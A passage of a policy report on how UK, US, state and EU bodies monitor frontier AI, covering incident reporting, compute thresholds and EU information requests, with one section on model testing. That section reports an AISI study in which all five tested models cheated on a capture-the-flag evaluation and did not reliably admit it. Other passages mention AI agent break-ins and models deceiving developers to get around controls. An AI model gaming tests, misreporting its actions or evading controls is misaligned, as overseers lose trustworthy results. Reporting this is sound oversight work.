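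By the action plan's first anniversary, regulators had also received more money for AI skills, according to *Regulatory aspects of national AI plan partially complete, UK govt says* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex. The government had consulted on an "AI Growth Lab", a sandbox meant to speed up approval of AI products, but had completed only some of the plan's regulatory tasks. *In UK's plan for AI-fueled growth, real progress on regulation is hard* (Hersey, 2026), also from MLex, reports that the government had made the least progress on the plan's regulatory part.

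Much less is documented about the functions that were supposed to monitor AI and the framework. No published version of the risk register or the evaluation plan is readily available, nor is any account of what the steering committee did. The work may have continued privately, since officials can keep a risk register and a committee can meet without publishing anything. But the government had said that outside groups would use the register and that it would publish the evaluation plan, so keeping either document internal would not fulfil those plans.

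The DRCF has taken on some of the coordination, although the white paper had found it insufficient. In December 2025 a parliamentarian asked what the government was doing to coordinate AI regulation across different bodies. The AI minister replied that regulators were already collaborating extensively (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In its work plan for 2026–27, the forum gives priority to AI and promises "cross-cutting insights", according to MLex's *Fast-moving AI set as priority for UK cross-agency regulatory oversight* (2026). The white paper had raised the possibility of expanding the forum, but it still has only four members.

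Parliament has not passed the proposed duty on regulators to have regard to the five principles. No published evaluation shows that regulators were applying the principles well enough to make the duty unnecessary. It seems to have lapsed because priorities changed, rather than because the government had tested the voluntary approach and found that it worked.

The government's letters to regulators show the change in priorities. In 2024 it encouraged them to analyse the AI risks in their sectors, compare the skills they had with those they needed and set out their plans for the following year. In January 2026 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, and Peter Kyle, then the business secretary, opened their template letter by calling economic growth "a top priority for the government" (Kendall and Kyle, 2026, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*). They asked 19 regulators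 for a plan to support safe AI innovation and a report on their progress every year.

These annual reports are the closest thing to the regular feedback the white paper promised, but they cover only part of what it proposed to measure. Regulators must report on how their approach has enabled AI-driven innovation and growth, as Narayan told Parliament in March 2026. A regulator could fully meet that requirement without saying how many people AI had harmed in its sector or what the regulator had done about it. The letters do refer to "safe" adoption, so regulators may report on risk as well.

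### Who holds the work in 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and almost immediately abolished DSIT, the department responsible for the central function. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet from 22 July, said that AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates government. Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, with an AI Taskforce to drive the overall strategy.

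Ollie Ilott, a director general, leads the Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Lord Vallance chairs it. In an earlier review of regulation, he persuaded ministers to include a sandbox in the 2023 white paper and warned that rushing to regulate AI could stifle innovation.

A letter from three ministers in September gave more detail. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported this division of the work:

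- The Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet has AISI and the adoption of AI across the civil service.
- The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade has AI growth, investment and infrastructure.
- The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport has cyber security and oversight of the technology sector, and takes over responsibility for the Information Commissioner's Office.

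The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works across the first two.

It is unclear where the central risk team went. The fact sheet mentions neither the team nor responsibility for AI regulation. The Cabinet Office is the most likely destination, because it took over AI strategy and AISI and announced the October plan on incident reporting. But the transfer of some of DSIT's work had still not been settled in September. MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) reports that the ministers told a parliamentary committee they expected to finalise the arrangements by the end of that month.

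Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, saw merit in spreading technology policy across government but worried that important issues would be given lower priority. Markson (2026), in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, quotes her warning that the changes risked "fragmenting these vital policy areas". Onwurah gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example of why somebody needed to be accountable. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, thought AI policy was the most fragmented area and questioned how much of it the AI minister would oversee day to day.

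The government replied that technology underpins every industry and public service, so a separate department risked isolating it. Moving the central functions to the Cabinet Office could even improve them. Ball points out that Britain's Government Digital Service had its early successes when the Cabinet Office could push reluctant departments to cooperate. A risk team in the Cabinet Office might have the same advantage when it asks a department to close a gap in a regulator's powers.

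The reorganisation is also relevant to the old question of whether to set up an independent body. The central function had no legal existence, so ministers could abolish its department without having to say what would happen to its work. An independent body set up by law would have kept its duties unless Parliament voted to remove them. AISI has no such protection either, but it is well known and has its own staff and name, so the government had to say in the fact sheet where it was going.

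### The criticisms made in 2023

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation that studies data and AI, objected in July 2023 that the plan relied on regulators to apply principles such as fairness, although much of the economy has no regulator to do so. For instance, no regulator comprehensively monitors recruitment and employment. Policing and education have an uneven mix of regulators, and often nobody directly regulates central government's use of algorithms in areas such as benefits.

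The government partly conceded the point in the white paper. It accepted that some AI risks might not clearly fall within any regulator's remit, and gave the central risk function the job of finding them. Regulators said in the consultation that some new risks did not clearly belong to any of them, and in 2024 the government promised to review gaps in their powers and remits. Finding gaps was a reasonable answer as long as someone then closed them, but in September 2026 Parliament's human rights committee was still reporting that no single body coordinated the response to AI harms.

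*Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, an academic paper in Internet Policy Review, saw advantages in sector regulators but argued that central government was increasingly trying to promote innovation by weakening checks on AI. It said that this, together with tensions between London and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, would make British AI governance less effective and harder to defend ethically.

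The UK government replied to similar complaints in the consultation by saying that its evaluation would examine whether the framework was dealing with risks appropriately and earning public trust. The public has not seen the results of that evaluation. The later emphasis on growth fits the article's prediction but does not prove it, because a regulator can help companies adopt AI without enforcing the law any less, and the requests of January 2026 did not take away anyone's powers. Figures on investigations and penalties would be better evidence than the wording of ministers' letters.

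The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, called for a pilot in which the companies developing the most advanced AI would share information with government. The central functions had no such arrangement. They would hear from industry through consultation and meetings, which are a poor way to learn about models that companies have not announced.

At a summit in November 2023, leading developers committed to let governments test their most powerful models, and the UK government set up AISI, outside the central functions, to run the tests. The government then said that AISI's findings would inform the central team's risk assessments. But voluntary tests of a finished model reveal little about what a company plans to train next, or what has gone wrong with the systems its own staff use.

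## Monitoring offices in the United States

On 30 October 2023, two days before the British summit opened, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required AI companies to tell the US government what they planned to train next. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. A later president can cancel it without a vote in Congress, just as it was issued without one, and Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order less than 15 months later.

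No single office is responsible for monitoring AI in the United States. A federal centre tests models by agreement with their developers. California's emergency services office receives reports of serious AI incidents, and from January 2027 an office in New York's financial regulator will do the same.

### The reporting duty of October 2023

The duty was in section 4.2 of the order, which appears in the official gazette as the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information about what industry can produce. Biden told the Commerce Department to use that law to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. These were general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security, the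 economy or public health. The companies had to report:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were kept secure;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful, and what the company had done in response.

Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. Officials could therefore have estimated what a company was able to train before the company decided to train it.

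The order required this information "on an ongoing basis" but set no deadlines. In January 2024 the White House said it had begun compelling developers to report. That September the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports. Each report would cover a company's plans for the next six months, and the company would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions.

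The bureau never finished the regulation. Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order had not required the government to publish what companies told it, so there is little public evidence of whether the reports influenced any decision. The Defense Production Act did not depend on the order, and a future president could try to use it the same way.

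### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The federal government kept testing AI models after Trump succeeded Biden. Under Biden, the Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the standards agency that had tested face recognition systems. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

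CAISI has since signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and neither change needed a vote in Congress.

Like AISI in Britain, CAISI can examine unreleased models only with the developers' permission. It can test a model, tell the developer and other agencies what it found, and publish the results, but it cannot fine a company or block a release. It needs no permission to study models that anyone can download, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its agreements with developers matter for models that companies keep on their own servers, which include the most capable American ones.

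In June 2026, after the duty to report on powerful models had ended, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a voluntary government review of some frontier models before release. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as an expansion of voluntary national security oversight that stops short of licensing, and notes that some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order.

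The voluntary review soon drew complaints from Senator Mark Warner and four fellow Democrats, who wrote to the administration in August about its "unpredictable" oversight and the opaque standards it used to judge whether a model threatened national security. According to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), the letter followed haphazard responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Warner is a political opponent of the administration, but a company could reasonably make the same complaint, because it cannot prepare for a review or judge whether the result was fair without knowing what the reviewers are looking for.

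CAISI's position is also insecure, because a commerce secretary created it and a later one could reorganise it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* discusses a House draft from June 2026 that would establish the centre in law.

### California's emergency services office

California's *SB 53*, a statute in force since January 2026, imposes reporting duties on "frontier developers", meaning those that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. This was also the main threshold for the federal reporting duty in Biden's order, which no longer applies.

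The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. The office receives two kinds of information about AI.

The first is reports of "critical safety incidents" from developers or members of the public. According to the state code as published by Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in a "short and plain statement" and say whether it involved a model in internal use. Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority might be the police, so the emergency services office will not always be told first.

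The second is confidential summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally. Only large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, have to send these. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* gives the interval as three months, although the statute lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule. The summaries partly close the gap that *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* described, because the state learns about systems that are not on the market. But the company writes the summary, and the statute gives the office no power to check it by examining the model.

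The office must review the incident reports that developers send. The office or the state attorney general may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or "appropriate" state agencies, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised totals, so the public had no official count of incidents during the law's first year. Only the attorney general can sue over a breach, and the penalty can be up to $1 million.

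The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. If a developer loses control of a model or someone steals its weights, the event counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 injured nobody, so whether a developer had to report a similar event might depend on whether the model had deceived its developer. A state that wants early warnings would also want reports of near misses.

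An emergency office is still a sensible place for some of this work. It is open around the clock, already deals with police and hospitals, and can act on an urgent report without first deciding whether anyone broke the law. It is a less obvious place to send a quarterly summary of how a company's unreleased models behave, because interpreting the summary takes a specialist.

### New York's office in the financial regulator

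New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which already oversees banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the first version in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports.

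New York's office will receive much the same information as California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that the two laws define catastrophic risk identically and require the same four items in incident reports. New York's office will also have two reporting channels, one of them for incidents.

The main difference for monitoring is how quickly developers must report an incident. They will have 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California and between two and 15 days under the EU's Code of Practice. New York's Department of Financial Services already gives banks and insurers 72 hours to report cyberattacks, so its staff have experience handling early reports from companies that do not yet know exactly what happened. A short deadline gives officials a better chance to help limit the damage, but the first report will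 often contain little information.

New York's office will also have more authority than California's, because it can make rules and enforce parts of the Act against large developers. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the version before the final amendment, under which the office would also register developers, charge them fees to pay for oversight and publish annual reports. With fees, the office would not have to compete with schools and hospitals for money every year, but it would depend on the industry it watches, as many financial regulators do.

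Davis Polk notes that the office may approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting. That would save companies from reporting the same event under several sets of rules. But if an approved federal rule required companies to report only to the federal government, New York could lose the direct reports that the Act was meant to provide.

### The proposed AI Safety Board

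On 29 September 2026 Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill, co-sponsored by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, that would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department. He asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate's commerce committee, objected, and the bill did not pass.

According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

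The early access would be the largest change because it would turn what CAISI now gets by agreement into a legal duty. But the ordinary deadline for reporting incidents would be twice as long as California's and ten times as long as New York's.

Schatz asked whether companies heading for the biggest stock market flotations in history would restrain themselves voluntarily when their shareholders stood to gain from speed. In an interview a few days later, he urged Congress to set safety rules before something "horrifying" happened (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*).

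Cruz said he shared the safety concerns but thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and said he was working with the Republican majority leader and a Democratic senator on a separate bill about catastrophic risk.

Cruz's objection to concentrated power has some merit, but it applies mainly to the board's power to enforce standards. A board that writes the standards, inspects the models and judges compliance could favour a company with friends in the administration or delay a rival's product. Congress could give a board the right to see models and receive incident reports while leaving penalties to the courts.

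On the day Cruz blocked the bill, Trump and several technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. It made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and said it might make sense, over time, to turn the steps it listed into law.

| Scheme and status | What comes in, and from whom | How quickly | What the office may do |
|---|---|---|---|
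| Executive Order 14110; ended January 2025 | Training plans, security measures and test results from developers; location and power of large computing clusters | Continuing duty; the draft regulation said quarterly | Commerce Department could demand reports; no power in section 4.2 to stop a model |
| CAISI; active | Access to models from companies with agreements | As agreed with each company | Test, advise and publish; no power to compel |
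| SB 53; in force since January 2026 | Incident reports from frontier developers and the public; summaries of internal risks from large developers | 15 days for incidents, 24 hours if lives are at risk; usually every three months for summaries | Review reports, share them within government and publish totals; attorney general seeks penalties |
| RAISE Act; in force from January 2027 | Incident reports from frontier developers and the public | 72 hours | Make rules and enforce parts of the Act |
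| AI Safety Board; bill blocked in September 2026 | New models, safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers | 45 days before release for models; 30 days or 72 hours for incidents | Set enforceable standards and security controls |

### Order, agreement or statute

Of the three schemes that have operated so far, Biden's order required the broadest range of information and was the easiest to abolish. Even if companies reported everything it required, the government got only about a year of data, which is too little to show a trend.

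The agreements lasted longer because both sides still wanted them. The government learns about models before its rivals do, and a company gets free expert testing and a better relationship with officials. But the agreements, like AISI's, do not show what would happen if a company refused a test. Outsiders also cannot insist on any particular test, because the government and the companies can renegotiate the terms between themselves.

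A statute keeps information flowing if the governor changes or a company changes its mind, but legislators have to agree on it first. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, found that the most demanding state proposals failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. California and New York accordingly left out one important Biden requirement, that companies report the training runs they are planning. Illinois has also enacted a frontier model law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress could still override all three states' laws, and Cruz's remarks about a patchwork suggest that some members would like to.

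A legal duty to report also does not ensure that the office receiving the reports has the expertise to use them. California's emergency office has a right to incident reports, but its main expertise is in other kinds of disaster. SB 53 allows but does not require the state to pass those reports to the federal government, where CAISI's scientists could study them. CAISI also has staff who can test frontier models, but it has no right to access the models.

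## What companies must tell the EU office

Unlike CAISI, the EU's AI Office has a legal right to information from companies. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep records that the Office can demand. It must also notify the Commission if training the model took a very large amount of computation. These duties apply to American and Chinese companies as well as European ones.

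The companies write almost all of these documents themselves. The Office can therefore learn a lot about a model without testing it, but only if the companies are candid and its staff can recognise a poor answer.

### Estimating training compute

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has them.

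The company does the counting. For most language models there is a simple approximation:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words that the model learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

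Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵

This is 20% over the threshold, so the company must notify the Commission. With 10 trillion tokens, the result would be 6 × 10²⁴, and the company would not have to notify it. Both results are far below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

The formula covers a single training run, but the Act counts all the computation that goes into a model's capabilities before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data (Recital 111). The smaller model would therefore cross the threshold if the company spent another 5 × 10²⁴ operations on, say, having it practise programming problems. The formula also needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. For example, training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens takes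 about 6 × 10²⁴ operations if only 50 billion parameters are active for each token.

The European Commission uses a much lower figure to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Its *General FAQ* on the guidelines for providers gives 10²³ operations as the usual minimum for a model that can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the number needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset (about 17 trillion tokens, by the same formula).

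A firm that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 4 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than anyone would use to train a chatbot on customer service records. Even then, the firm has to document only its own changes.

### Notifying the Commission

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when its model passes the threshold or when it becomes known that it will. A developer that has reserved enough chips to train on 20 trillion tokens can calculate before training begins whether its model will pass the threshold, so it could notify the Commission months before there is a finished model to test.

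These notifications give the Office part of the record of large training runs that the European Parliament wanted in 2023. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, but it must also protect trade secrets, and Article 52 does not require it to publish the notifications.

The Act can apply to models that a company never sells. Under the Commission's guidelines, using a model internally can count as putting it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act just because it stays in-house.

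On that reading, the Act might cover an unreleased model that checks customers' messages for misuse. A company that used the same model only to test research ideas would have a better argument that it did not have to notify anyone. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

A company whose model is over the threshold can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but it must do so in its notification and support the argument with evidence. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when the company hears of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

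### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model that used less than 10²⁵ operations. It can do so on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider, including:

- the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data;
- how the model does on capability tests, how autonomously it can act and which tools it can use;
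- how many people and businesses use it, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

A company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but it must give new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the company must wait another six months before asking again.

Designation lets the Commission deal with a small model that is unusually good at, for instance, finding security flaws in software. The model's developer has no duty to notify the Commission, so the Office would first have to learn of the model from its own tests, the panel, a complaint or the news.

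### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

Critics of the threshold object that training compute doesn't measure what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which passes on some of the large model's skills with little compute. A model's danger also depends on its safeguards and on who can use it, neither of which affects the number of operations in training.

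Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. The law presumes that models above the threshold are among the most advanced, but some of these would be well behind the best. A smaller model below the threshold could be more dangerous than any of them, and its developer would not have to report it.

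Raising the threshold would solve only one of these problems. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). This would spare companies whose models have fallen behind, but it would also exempt more models at a time when each unit of computation yields more capability than before.

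Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, was among the experts who supported a proposal to revise the threshold and let companies rebut the presumption. Allowing rebuttal seems more promising to me than revising the threshold, because it lets the Commission look at the particular model.

 The Act already allows it, though only "exceptionally".

The Commission must update the threshold when technology makes that necessary, and it can do so without reopening the Act, but it has moved slowly. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave the criteria for systemic risk lower priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change. Better criteria would do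 more than a new threshold to catch small but capable models.

A company knows how much compute it plans to use before it trains a model, but it can't test the model's capabilities until the model exists. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide who should notify the Commission, but a worse way to decide who should carry out expensive safety work. The Act uses the same compute threshold for both.

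### Documentation for the Office and for other companies

Providers of general-purpose models must keep up-to-date technical documentation and give it to the Office on request, whether or not their models pose a systemic risk. Article 53 and Annex XI of the Act require the documentation to cover the model's design, training process and data, the computing resources used and the energy consumed. National authorities that need it can ask the Office to obtain it for them.

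A second set of documents goes to companies that build products on the model. They cover what the model is for, how to integrate it and what kind of data it was trained on. In the earlier example, the firm that made the hiring tool could use these documents to look for the reason it rejects women unfairly, and the national authority could check whether the firm had read them.

Providers must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. The summary should give an overview of the data and list the main collections, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, an announcement reposted by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

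Developers of free and open-source models can skip both sets of documentation if they publish the model's weights and architecture and do not charge for the model. They still need the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

The Office may have little information on models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, because companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for those models.

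### The Code of Practice and its model reports

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out documents that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Most relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, PPC Land reported. Companies that have not signed must explain to the Office how else they will comply, and the Commission judges whether that is adequate.

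Each company that signs the Code writes a safety and security framework describing how it manages risk across its models. In the framework, the company defines levels of risk, the safeguards it will use at each level and the point at which a risk would be unacceptable. It also states who in the company is responsible and when it expects its models to reach the next level. The company must adopt the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must give the Office the framework within five working days of adopting it.

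A model report describes what a single model can do and how the company tested it. It includes samples of the model's answers and any reports by outside evaluators. It must also explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would change that judgment. This explanation is probably the most useful part for the Office, because officials can compare it with the limits the company set in its framework before it knew the test results.

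The model report is due by the day of release. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more working days if it sends a shorter interim report. Companies must update the report when the risks change materially and, for their most capable models, usually at least every six months.

As a result, the Office may know about a large training run months in advance but receive the full test results only when the public can already use the model. Companies can share drafts earlier, and their regular dialogues with the Office may encourage that. But the Code does not give officials a fixed period to read the report and raise objections before a launch.

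| Document | Who provides it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Providers of models over 10²⁵ operations | Within two weeks of passing the threshold or knowing that the model will | Commission |
| Technical documentation | All providers, except for qualifying open-source models | On request | AI Office, and national authorities through it |
| Documentation for product builders | All providers, except for qualifying open-source models | Without waiting for a request | Companies that build on the model |
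| Summary of training data | All providers | Public | Everyone |
| Safety and security framework | Code signatories whose models have systemic risk | Within five working days of adoption | AI Office |
| Model report | Code signatories whose models have systemic risk | By release, or up to 15 working days later with an interim report | AI Office |

Companies send their notifications, frameworks and model reports through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

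### How a request under Article 91 works

When these documents leave something unclear, the Office usually starts by talking to the provider. It has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since 2025 and describes them as its "first tool of choice". During the first year, it treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out all their commitments. The European Commission's *Article 91* allows but does not require the Office to hold a structured dialogue before making a formal request.

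The Commission can then request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, or any other information it needs to assess whether the company is complying. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work.

Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 91 does not set the number of days, so the Commission can allow more time for a complicated question than for a copy of an existing document.

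A company's authorised representatives have to reply. Its lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for what they write, including any misleading answers.

The Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. More detailed rules apply once the Commission opens formal proceedings that could end in a fine. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows it to ask a company to justify each claim of confidentiality and supply a version of the document with the confidential parts removed. If the company does not, the Commission may assume that the document contains nothing confidential. If the Commission disagrees with a claim, it must give the company a week to object before it discloses anything.

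These rules also affect companies that are not under investigation. A company facing a fine has the right to see the evidence, which may include documents from a competitor. To protect those documents, the Commission can show the full file only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who are not allowed to share its contents with their client.

The Commission can fine a company for a false answer even if its model is safe. It may also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

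Reports differ on when the Commission can fine a company for not replying. Stan reported that it can fine a company for refusing a request. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes an extra step, in which the Commission sends a second demand and can fine the company if it ignores that too. The letters sent in August were titled "Simple request for information", which fits Euractiv's account. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can fine a company for answering a "simple request" falsely, but it has to adopt a formal decision before it can punish a company for not replying.

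### The first requests, August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. Two days later, Euractiv published an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that requests had gone out that week. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had sent these requests to more than 30 companies, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported.

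The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said they were based around the world and included some developers of the most advanced models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request.

The questions on safety dealt mainly with security. The Commission asked how companies protected their models and physical infrastructure, and especially how they would stop a person or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators got, what companies did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of a model after release. The letters followed the summer's break-ins by AI agents, but these questions cover a company's safety work more broadly.

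The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data, or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had earlier found that many companies' summaries gave little information and that some companies had published none.

Euractiv reports that "more than 30" companies received copyright questions, whereas The Star gives that figure as the total. Mätzler's account suggests that both could be right. It describes a request to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions under Article 55 for those whose models had systemic risk, so the companies that got safety questions may have been a smaller group among these 30 or more.

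The list of companies that received letters would not show which ones had satisfied the Office or broken the law. Virkkunen said the safety questions did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. Those companies may have answered the same questions informally. The Office probably gets faster and franker answers that way, but Article 91's warning about fines for misleading information applies only to formal requests.

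No readily available public source describes how the companies replied or what deadline they had. Mätzler wrote in December that the requests were less simple than their title implied, and that the Office now expected companies to have their documentation ready. The firm earns money by helping providers comply, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty, but it also saw the Office's approach first-hand.

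Outsiders can follow the copyright questions more easily than the safety ones. Companies must publish their training data summaries, so anyone can check whether a company that had not published one as of August has done so since. A company's answer about how it protects its model's weights will stay in the Commission's files, and publishing it in full could help someone steal them.

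## Testing AI models: access and technical staff

An office that reads only a company's documents learns which tests the company ran and how it interpreted the results. Someone outside the company has to use the model to check those results or to try something the company didn't think of.

The EU has given the AI Office a legal right to test general-purpose models, while the UK depends on companies agreeing to give AISI access to their models. AISI has published a long series of tests so far, but there is no public sign that the AI Office has used its right.

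### What an office learns by testing

Companies choose their own tests and run them under their own conditions, which makes it hard for officials to compare two companies' reports. An outside tester can give every model the same tasks. When AISI did this for cyberattack skills, it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, did about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government can use this gap to estimate roughly how long it has to prepare after a dangerous skill first appears in a closed model, before people can download a model with the same skill and run it without the company's safeguards.

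Testing can also reveal that a good score is wrong. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), each model had to find a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer environment. The rules allowed hacking, but only within a set scope. A second AI model then read the full record of each attempt and flagged any that broke the rules. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time.

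The true rates may be higher, because the AI monitor could have missed some cases. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, so AISI thinks how a company trains its model has a large effect. When researchers asked the models about their actions, the models did not reliably acknowledge the cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

A model that cheats can appear to have a skill it lacks. A company that doesn't read the records closely might then put an inflated score in its model report in good faith, and an official reading the report couldn't tell. AISI says it reviews the records by hand for all the capability results it publishes. It also says cheating significantly affected an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that tests models.

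### The EU's power to evaluate models

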